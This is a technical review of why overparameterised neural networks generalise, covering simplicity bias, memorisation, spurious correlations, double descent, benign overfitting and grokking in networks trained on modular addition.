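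One study examined functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, giving 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The study's measure of a function's complexity, K, is based on Lempel–Ziv compression of its string. The researchers drew random parameters for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced.

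The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a function picked uniformly at random is almost certain to be complex. But the probability that the network produced a particular function of complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K). These effects cancel, so the network was about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. If the bias were slightly weaker, with the probability falling as 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 100 would together be 32 times as likely as those with a complexity of 50.

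Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work could not change the bias much, so some other property of networks might have explained the networks' success. They therefore used a type of network whose bias weakens when its initial parameters are more spread out. They trained strongly and weakly biased versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until both fitted perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. The strongly biased version did much better when the true function was simple, and both did poorly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2 × 10^19 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

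Spreading out the initial parameters might also have harmed training in some other way, but Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions without simulating training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying this by the probability that random parameters produce a function of that complexity gave a good match to what the trained networks had learned. This evidence is strong for the toy problem, but the evidence for images is weaker. Networks with more spread-out initial parameters did worse on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but the prediction was infeasible there, and the team had to use a different measure of complexity.

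Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that simplicity depends on the language of description applies here too, although Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures. "Simple" can't mean "having few parameters", because in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others, as Inception does than the perceptron.

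### Why it can pay to memorise rare examples

A preference for simplicity makes it more puzzling that networks also fit odd and mislabelled examples. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner must fit such examples to be as accurate as possible. Photographs of birds, for instance, fall into many groups that differ in species, angle and setting. A few groups are common, but a large share of the photographs belongs to rare ones.

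Suppose a training set has only one photograph from some group, and nothing else in the data reveals its label. Memorising the label is the only way to get that group right if it appears again, but gains nothing if the photograph is a one-off outlier. One example isn't enough to tell which it is, so the best policy is to memorise the label in either case. This means memorising some wrong labels too, because a lone example's label is still more likely to be right than any alternative. In a common group, a wrong label could be detected from the other examples.

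Feldman calculates how much not memorising adds to test error for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their group. Such a group makes up, on average, 0.47/50,000 of new data, so each lone example that the learner fails to fit adds about that much to its test error. With ten equally common classes, fitting none of the lone examples adds about 7 percentage points in total, while the best possible learner has an error of about 15 per cent.

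*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory by scoring how far networks had memorised each label. The score is the probability that a network classifies a training example correctly, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training. Feldman and Zhang estimated it by training thousands of networks on random 70 per cent subsets of the data and comparing, for each example, the networks trained with it and those trained without it. Leaving out examples one at a time would have taken millions of training runs.

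About 32 per cent of ImageNet examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Memorised examples therefore contributed slightly more to test accuracy than typical ones.

Feldman and Zhang also found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, in which one memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2 per cent of the training set, reduced overall accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Nearly all of the loss came from the test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent. The theory predicts this if each memorised image represents a small group.

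Some of this benefit is an artefact of the datasets, because in the pairs with the largest effects the two images were usually near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs, which would be less common in real use. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs had smaller effects, and these mostly showed similar scenes from different sets. In ImageNet, only 2.9 per cent of test images belonged to any such pair, so most of the network's accuracy did not depend on these pairs. The same issue arises in language models with rare facts in text.

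### Learning the wrong regularity

A network can learn a real and simple regularity that is not the one people wanted it to learn. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave ResNet-50, a standard classifier, a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Its top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64 per cent. The same design learned to rely on shape when they trained it on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so texture had been easier to learn from the original data.

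Researchers call such a regularity a shortcut, or a spurious correlation. In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev and colleagues (2023) argue for distrusting trivial solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades, because such solutions probably rely on superficial features of the training data. Simplicity bias therefore helps only when the intended rule is simpler than the other rules that fit the data.

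In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how shortcuts depend on model size. One task was to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Few of the blond people in the data were men, so gender was a useful shortcut. They split the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender, gave each group equal total weight in training, and recorded the error in the group the model classified worst.

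The narrowest network had an error of 25.6 per cent on new photographs from its worst group. As the network grew to as much as 96 times that width, its average test error fell and its training error reached zero, but its error on new photographs of blond men, the worst group, rose above 60 per cent. The large networks had fitted every photograph of a blond man in the training set but misclassified most new ones. When the groups were not weighted equally in training, networks of all sizes did badly on the worst group.

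Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible, and tested the explanation on artificial data. Each of 3,000 examples had a noisy "core" signal of its true class and a much clearer spurious signal, which pointed to the wrong class in 10 per cent of cases. The best rule based on the core signal alone gets about 16 per cent of examples wrong, so a model using it would have to memorise about 480 exceptions, compared with 300 for a model using the spurious signal. Large models relied on the spurious signal, while small ones, which could not memorise the exceptions, relied mainly on the core signal. When they removed the spurious signal or made the groups equal in size, large models did best on the worst-performing group as well.

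*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen during training. Suppose that 90 per cent of cows in the training images stand on grass and 90 per cent of camels on sand. The network learns the background first because it is easier, so it misclassifies the cows on sand and the camels on grass. If the images have no other distinguishing details, the network can correct these errors only by learning what the animals look like. But if each image has its own irrelevant details, the network can use them to memorise the exceptions. Training error then falls to zero without the network having to learn what the animals look like.

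Bayat and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. If the images contain enough irrelevant detail and the background signal is strong enough, the classifier labels every training image correctly but labels almost every new image by its background. If new cows and camels are equally common on grass and sand, it is right only half the time. They also devised a training method that gives more weight to examples that a network misclassifies when they are left out of its training. On the hair-colour task, the method raised accuracy on the worst group from 54 to 90 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 95 to 92 per cent.

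These results are compatible with Feldman's. Memorising a label helps when nothing else in the data would have predicted it. But the other cows contain the information needed to classify the cow on sand, and once the network memorises that image, training no longer pushes it to use that information. In both cases the network may predict well on average. A network that classifies animals by background is right nine times in ten on new images like those it trained on, so it has captured structure in the predictive sense, but it fails when animals and backgrounds no longer go together.

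### Does scale remove shortcuts?

Sagawa and colleagues' networks were small by current standards, and larger models trained on more varied data might do better. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which more accurate ImageNet classifiers relied less on backgrounds. But *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models of various kinds on 124 spurious patterns in realistic images, and even the best still frequently relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped the models avoid relying on spurious patterns they had not seen before, but made them worse overall.

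*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports the broadest test. It compares 194 models that match images with captions, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and 13 million to 12.8 billion training examples. It tests them on ImageNet, the hair-colour task, and a task with two shortcuts, in which the model must tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may mislead. This table gives the rank correlation between scale and accuracy, where 1 would mean that larger models or datasets always did better. On the last two tasks, accuracy is for the group on which the model does worst.

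| | ImageNet | Hair colour (one shortcut) | Cars (two shortcuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only model size varied. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them. On the car task, it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 percentage points. Because the split is so even, the average is poor evidence that size hurts performance on the car task, but there is also no sign that size reliably helps.

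The choice of data seemed to matter more. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7 per cent on the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1 per cent for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, although the two averages cover different models. With model family, image resolution and patch size fixed, larger and better-filtered datasets still tended to give better results.

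## Linear regression with more parameters than data points

For linear regression, we can calculate exactly why one model that fits its training data predicts well and another predicts badly, which nobody can yet do for image classifiers. Each example has p numbers, called features, and an outcome, which is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The model's parameters are its estimates of the p weights. If there are n examples and fewer than n parameters, the model usually can't match every noisy outcome. With more than n parameters, it can match them all in infinitely many ways.

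The features can be any functions of the raw inputs, so linear regression can fit curves as well as straight lines. It can also approximate some neural networks, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). If a network has so many parameters that training barely changes any of them, its output is nearly a linear function of those changes. Training it is then roughly linear regression with very many fixed features. Most useful networks also learn their features, which this approximation leaves out.

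### Bias and variance

Suppose we repeat the ball-throwing experiment many times, with new sensor errors each time, and fit the same kind of curve to each set of readings. The bias at a given moment is the difference between the average prediction and the true height. The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their average. The expected squared error on a new reading is the irreducible loss plus the squared bias plus the variance. The last two terms make up the excess error.

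A straight line fitted to the readings has little variance, but its bias is more than six metres at the top of the throw. The degree-19 polynomial has no bias, since it can reproduce the parabola exactly, but its variance is very large. The fitted parabola has no bias and a variance of about 0.04 square metres, so its test loss is 0.29 rather than 0.25.

Textbooks generalise from such cases that adding parameters reduces bias but increases variance, so test error should first fall and then rise, forming a U. On this view, a model large enough to fit the noise exactly should predict badly.

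### How gradient descent chooses an exact fit

Least squares, the standard method, minimises the sum of squared errors on the training data. When many sets of weights reduce this sum to zero, the weights we find depend on how we search. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In linear regression, each step adds every training example's features to the weights, scaled in proportion to the current error on that example.

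Suppose the only training example has features (1, 2) and outcome 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly. If gradient descent starts from (0, 0), every step adds a multiple of (1, 2), so it ends at (1, 2). This is the exact fit with the smallest norm, or length. Its squared weights sum to 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

The same holds for any number of examples, if the steps are small enough. Two exact fits make the same predictions on the training examples, so the difference between them is perpendicular to the features of every example. Gradient descent from zero never moves in such a direction, so by Pythagoras's theorem any other exact fit is longer than the one it finds.

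*Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines* gives the general rule that gradient descent on a linear model finds the exact fit nearest to where it started. Starting from weights of (3, 0), it ends at (3.4, 0.8). For a new example with features (2, −1), these weights predict 6, while those found by starting from zero predict 0. The training example contains no information about this direction, so training leaves both predictions unchanged.

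The weights (1, 2) + c × (2, −1) fit the training example exactly for every value of c, and they predict 5c for the new example. A model can therefore fit the training example exactly and still make any prediction for the new one. Generalisation depends on the rule that selects one exact fit, and on how well that rule suits the data.

### What a small norm guarantees

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, derive a guarantee for the smallest-norm fit without assuming that the data are random. For a single new example, the squared error equals the squared distance from its feature vector to the nearest linear combination of the training feature vectors, multiplied by how much the sum of the model's squared weights must grow to fit the new example as well.

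Suppose the outcome for the new example (2, −1) is 3. The model predicted 0, so its squared error is 9. The new features are perpendicular to (1, 2), so the squared distance is their squared length, 5. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (2.2, 1.4), whose squares sum to 6.8, an increase of 1.8. Multiplying the squared distance by this increase gives 5 × 1.8 = 9, which equals the squared error. For several new examples at once, a similar product gives an upper bound on the average error.

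For the last step, suppose that all examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and that some set of true weights fits every one exactly. The smallest norm among weights that fit the data never decreases as examples are added and never exceeds the norm of the true weights, so large increases must become rare. Averaged over sample sizes from 1 to n, the expected error is at most R²W/n, where R is the greatest possible length of an example's feature vector and W is the sum of the squared true weights.

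This argument fails when outcomes are noisy, because the true weights no longer fit them exactly, so the norm of the true weights no longer limits the norm of the fitted weights. The model needs additional weight to fit the noise, and the question is how much this harms its predictions.

### Double descent in a formula

Hastie and colleagues calculated the damage. In their simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Let g be the number of parameters per example, r² the sum of the squared true weights, and s² the variance of the noise. As the data and the model grow together with g fixed, the excess error of the smallest-norm fit approaches

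- s²g/(1 − g) when g is below 1
- r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) when g is above 1.

The term with r² is squared bias, and the terms with s² are variance. A model that predicts zero for everything has an excess error of r². The table uses r² = 1 and s² = 0.2. Its last column shows ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights and so does not fit the training data exactly.

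| Parameters per example (g) | Examples, if there are 1,000 parameters | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Excess error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.09 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The error rises without limit as g approaches 1, the interpolation threshold, and then falls again as g increases further, a pattern called double descent. At the threshold, only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and noise can make those weights large. For example, suppose two training examples have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and noise makes their outcomes differ by 0.5. The second weight must then be 5. If the examples also have a third feature, with values 0 and 1, weights of about 0.05 and 0.5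 on the second and third features can fit the same difference. With more features, the model can fit the same noise with smaller weights, so the variance falls.

But bias increases past the threshold. The smallest-norm fit is a weighted sum of the n training examples' features, so it can vary in only n of the p directions. On average it recovers a fraction n/p, or 1/g, of the sum of squared true weights. For r² = 1 and s² = 0.2, the second descent ends at g = 1.8, where the error is 0.69. The error then rises towards 1, the error of always predicting zero. If the noise variance is at least r², an exact fit past the threshold is always worse than predicting zero.

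The table also shows that more data can make predictions worse. With 1,000 parameters, increasing the number of examples from 500 to 909 triples the excess error, because it moves the model towards the threshold. The best ridge penalty prevents this, and Hastie and colleagues proved that it is better than the exact fit at every value of g in this setting. Stopping gradient descent early also avoids an exact fit. Wharton's *Towards a Less Conservative Theory of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract, reports that early stopping is statistically at least as good as a ridge penalty on every linear regression problem. So when features are uncorrelated, fitting the noise exactly does not improve predictions.

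### When larger models keep improving

In the formula, increasing p makes the model bigger but also makes the problem harder, because it spreads the same signal over more features. Hastie and colleagues also considered models that leave out some relevant features. Adding parameters then lets the model use more of the signal, so bias can fall for a while even past the threshold. If the missing features matter enough, error can be lowest with more parameters than examples, though it eventually rises again as parameters are added.

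The result changes when the features all reflect a few hidden variables. For example, the features might be a student's marks on thousands of test questions, and the outcome might depend on a few underlying abilities. Each mark is a noisy measurement of those abilities, so every new question adds information about them. A model with small weights on thousands of marks averages out the noise in each one. For natural choices of the settings, Hastie and colleagues found that error keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest as g goes to infinity. When g is large, the best ridge penalty is zero, so an exact fit is best.

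The learning method is the same in both cases, and only the data differ. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from two decades of research that a large number of dimensions is rarely the fundamental obstacle, because structure such as a small set of relevant features can make learning possible.

### Benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm fit can match noisy outcomes exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. They describe the features by their variances along uncorrelated directions, sorted from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions remain after the first k:

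- r_k is the sum of the remaining variances divided by the largest of them.
- R_k is the square of that sum divided by the sum of the squared variances.

Both r_k and R_k equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The first k* directions are strong, and the rest are weak. Up to constant factors, noise adds s²(k*/n + n/R_k*) to the excess error.

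Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten strong directions with a variance of 1, and a million weak directions with a variance of 0.0001 each. Overfitting is benign when three ratios are small:

| Ratio | Why it must be small | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| r₀/n | Otherwise the fit shrinks or distorts the signal | 110/1,000 = 0.11 |
| k*/n | Otherwise noise disturbs the weights on the strong directions | 10/1,000 = 0.01 |
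| n/R_k* | Otherwise the noise stored in the weak directions affects new predictions | 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 |

Each example's weak features have squares that sum to about 100, while the weak features of two different examples are almost perpendicular, with a typical inner product of 0.1. If the model uses one example's weak features to fit an error of 1, its prediction for another input changes by only about 0.1/100, or 0.001. A thousand such changes with random signs add up to about 0.03, and the square of this is 0.001. The model therefore fits every noisy training outcome exactly, but the memorised noise adds only about 0.1 per cent of the noise variance to its squared error on new inputs.

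The model learns the signal separately, through its weights on the ten strong directions. These weights are about 9 per cent too small, because the model also fits some of the signal through the fingerprints. Noise in the ten weights adds roughly another 1 per cent of the noise variance to the error. The model can therefore retain its training data and still predict well, because it uses different directions for each. This depends on new inputs resembling the old ones. If the weak features varied ten times as widely in new data, the memorised noise would add a hundred times as much error.

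Uncorrelated features with equal variances can't meet these conditions because both effective ranks equal p, which would have to be much smaller than n to preserve the signal and much larger than n to absorb the noise. The very large models in the earlier table therefore learn almost nothing. Overfitting is benign only when a few directions carry the signal and a great many low-variance directions absorb the noise.

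The conditions for benign overfitting are especially narrow when the data has infinitely many dimensions and fixed variances. If λ_k falls as 1/k², r_k is roughly k, so k* is proportional to n, and the excess error stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance however much data there is. Overfitting is benign only if the variances fall more slowly, at a rate barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. In finite dimensions, overfitting can be benign even when the variances fall very quickly, if the features also contain a little independent noise. This requires many more dimensions than examples, and the total variance of the feature noise must be small relative to n but not exponentially small.

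Whether overfitting is benign also depends on how "smallest" is defined. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) obtains the same criteria as Bartlett and colleagues for the usual norm. For other norms, such as the sum of the absolute weights, the answer can depend on whether the features follow a bell curve, even in well-studied cases. Bartlett and colleagues warn that their theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, even those that behave almost linearly, because it assumes that the features are built from independent components.

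### Double descent in experiments

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made double descent widely known in 2019, with experiments on several learning methods. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated the experiments that did not involve neural networks, mainly using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. One was a linear regression whose features were random waves computed from the pixels. Its test error peaked when the number of waves reached 10,000, the number of training images, and then fell again.

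The other experiments used decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves and predict each group's average outcome. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in a single tree. Once the tree could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging the predictions of more and more trees. They also tested boosting, in which each new small tree corrects the errors of those before it. They added trees until the training error was close to zero, then averaged several boosted models.

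In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks for image classification and translation, most clearly when they had randomised some of the training labels. They also found that, for some sizes of translation model, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000, because the larger dataset moved the interpolation threshold to about the size of those models. Most large language models do not fit their training text exactly, so they are unlikely to be past such a threshold.

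Curth and colleagues argue that, outside deep learning, the strange shape of the curve comes from how researchers count parameters. In the tree experiment, the horizontal axis first counts leaves and then trees. If the number of trees is fixed, test error follows an ordinary U or L shape as the number of leaves increases. If the number of leaves is fixed, adding trees reduces the error at first and then has little effect. The peak occurs where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

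The regression has a similar switch, though a less obvious one. Curth and colleagues proved that the smallest-norm fit with more than n features is equivalent to a two-step procedure that first condenses the features into n combinations, without using the outcomes, and then fits n weights by ordinary least squares. Extra features therefore improve the combinations but don't increase the number of fitted weights. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of extra features and the number of fitted weights separately, each produced an ordinary curve. By switching between the two several times, they could create several peaks. They also produced a second descent in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

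They propose counting effective parameters instead. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and the effective number is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over inputs. For a nearest-neighbour method that averages k neighbours, it is n/k. For the smallest-norm fit past the threshold, it is n at the training inputs, where each prediction depends only on the outcome at that input. It can be far lower at new inputs, where the model in the example of benign overfitting has only about nine effective parameters out of about a million. In the experiments, the effective number stopped rising at the switch, and plotting error against it produced ordinary U-shaped curves.

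This explains why larger models can have less variance, but the number of effective parameters doesn't measure bias. In the formula for uncorrelated features, models with g = 0.5 and g = 2 both have n effective parameters at new inputs, yet their excess errors are 0.20 and 0.70. Low effective complexity helps only if the model keeps the right part of the signal. Curth and colleagues leave open whether their explanation extends to deep networks.

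### Networks that learn their features

The linear theory explains little about how training shapes what a network learns. Bartlett addresses this question in a paper for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, listed in *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* as "Modern Machine Learning Methods". The paper covers benign overfitting, implicit bias (the tendency of a training method to reach certain solutions over others) and unstable optimisation. Bartlett (2025), in *Benefits of instability in gradient optimization methods*, describes unstable optimisation as training with steps so large that the loss oscillates, which often works better in practice. The proof that gradient descent finds the smallest-norm fit assumes much smaller steps.

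*How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple network that learns its own features. The network takes d numbers as input and has p hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The output is the sum of these squares minus a constant, so training determines which weighted sums the network uses. The true function has the same form, with components whose strength falls as i^(−γ), where i is the component's rank. The paper's predictions come from statistical physics methods that do not amount to a rigorous proof, but they closely matched simulations with 400 inputs.

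With little regularisation and a number of examples n between d and d², the excess error first falls with width p as p^(1−2γ), because more units can represent more components of the true function. Past a width of about (n/d)^(1/2γ), the error rises in proportion to dp/n, because the extra units mostly fit noise. It peaks where the number of parameters, dp, is about equal to n, then falls in proportion to n/(dp) before levelling off.

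Well away from the threshold, these rising and falling stages match the variance terms in the linear formula, which are roughly s²g and s²/g, with g = dp/n. So learning features removes neither the peak nor the range where more data increases the error. During the second descent, the excess error is proportional to n, so doubling the data at a fixed width doubles it.

The harm comes from adding data without adjusting the model. Girardin and colleagues found that choosing either the best width or the best regularisation is enough to make the excess error fall at the fastest rate any method can achieve, (n/d)^(−(1−1/2γ)). With γ = 1.25, as in their simulations, ten times as much data reduces the excess error to about a quarter. The best width is far below the interpolation threshold and grows only as (n/d)^0.4, so with ten times as much data, the best network is about two and a half times as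 wide.

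## Small networks that learn modular addition

The features that neural networks learn are usually hard to interpret, but researchers have worked them out for small networks trained on modular addition. This task has a known rule and no noise, so we can check whether a network has learned the rule or just something that predicts well.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. In these experiments, p is usually prime. All the sums fit in a table with p rows and p columns. The network trains on some of the cells and has to fill in the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

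A nearest-neighbour rule gets every unseen sum wrong, because it copies the answer of the most similar stored example. That example shares one of its two inputs with the new sum, and no answer occurs twice in the same row or column of the addition table.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97. Apart from the cells where the first number is zero, this is the table for subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The network fitted nearly all its training examples within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half of the table barely improved for the first 100,000 steps, then approached 100 per cent near step one million. They called this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

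With less data, the network could still reach 100 per cent accuracy on new examples, but it took longer. On a related task of combining permutations of five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point removed increased the number of steps it needed by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger shares of the table, accuracy on training and new examples tended to rise together.

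### The mechanism

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. It saw 30 per cent of the table, or about 3,800 of the 12,769 pairs. They found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. The angle w is 360k/113 degrees, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
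2. It combines these coordinates into those of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, since adding 113 brings the point back to the same place.

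We can do this by hand for 5 + 4 modulo 7. With a frequency of 1, each unit is a turn of 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 has coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97) for the sum, which is the point for 2, the right answer. The table shows the scores for this frequency and for a frequency of 2.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
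| Score, frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone would give the right answer the highest score, but adding the two increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters more for larger moduli. Modulo 113, a frequency of 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, almost as high as the right answer's score. A frequency of 35 gives the same wrong answer a score of −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

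### Evidence that the network uses it

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c.

Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Keeping only the five reduced the test loss by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the sine and cosine of the sum at each of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

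Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method, with three or four frequencies each. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron, and the starting weights determine which one dominates.

Once they knew the final mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could track its growth across epochs (passes through the training data) with two measures. "Restricted loss" is the loss when the network's scores contain only the five frequencies. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs when the scores contain everything except those frequencies.

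| Epochs | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the training pairs | Training loss and excluded loss fall, but test loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular mechanism forms | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Test loss falls suddenly, and the weights shrink sharply |

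The rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly relied on the rule, even for pairs it had already memorised. The mechanism therefore grew gradually for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) gives a more extreme example. With an unusual training method, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent while training loss varied by less than 8 per cent.

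*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. But researchers typically have to understand the finished mechanism before they can define the measures, so it is hard to forecast a jump with them.

### Do all networks use the same mechanism?

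Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the Clock and argue that similar networks often use another, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of a and b, which a transformer can do with attention. The Pizza only averages the two points. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and a + b determines which line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line.

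This method works less well when a and b are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. The right answer's score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| instead of 1. In the example modulo 7 with a frequency of 1, the score is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 0 + 3. In a network without trainable attention, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the scores from each circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock.

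Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reply that the supposed Clock networks also add the two points. They analysed networks that Zhong's team had trained and found nearly identical disc-shaped representations in both kinds of network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these solutions as versions of one algorithm, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and together they leave only one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

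Both sides of the dispute agree that the networks represent numbers as points on circles at a few frequencies, but they disagree about how the networks combine the two inputs. The training method seems to have little effect on the algorithm a network learns, provided the network generalises. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, compared many training methods on addition modulo 31. With some methods the network only memorised the training data, but all the methods that led to grokking produced the same kind of periodic computation. The effective number of neurons that carried it out ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256.

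### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

Most of these experiments use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much like the ridge penalty in linear regression. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay favours the rule because the rule needs smaller weights. Once a network answers every training pair correctly, it can reduce its loss further by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay counteracts this growth, so training favours the mechanism that produces a given confidence with the smallest weights.

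A network needs larger weights to memorise more pairs, but the rule takes weights of the same size for 3,000 pairs as for 12,000. Above some critical number of pairs, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does. Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises, since otherwise it would generalise straight away.

Varma and colleagues first measured how large a network's weights had to be to reach a given confidence. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights, while networks that used the rule did not. The theory also predicted that a network could stop using the rule after learning it. To test this, they trained networks on the whole table until they had generalised, then continued training on a small part of it. When this part was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining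 pairs fell from perfect to almost zero. As predicted, the critical size did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

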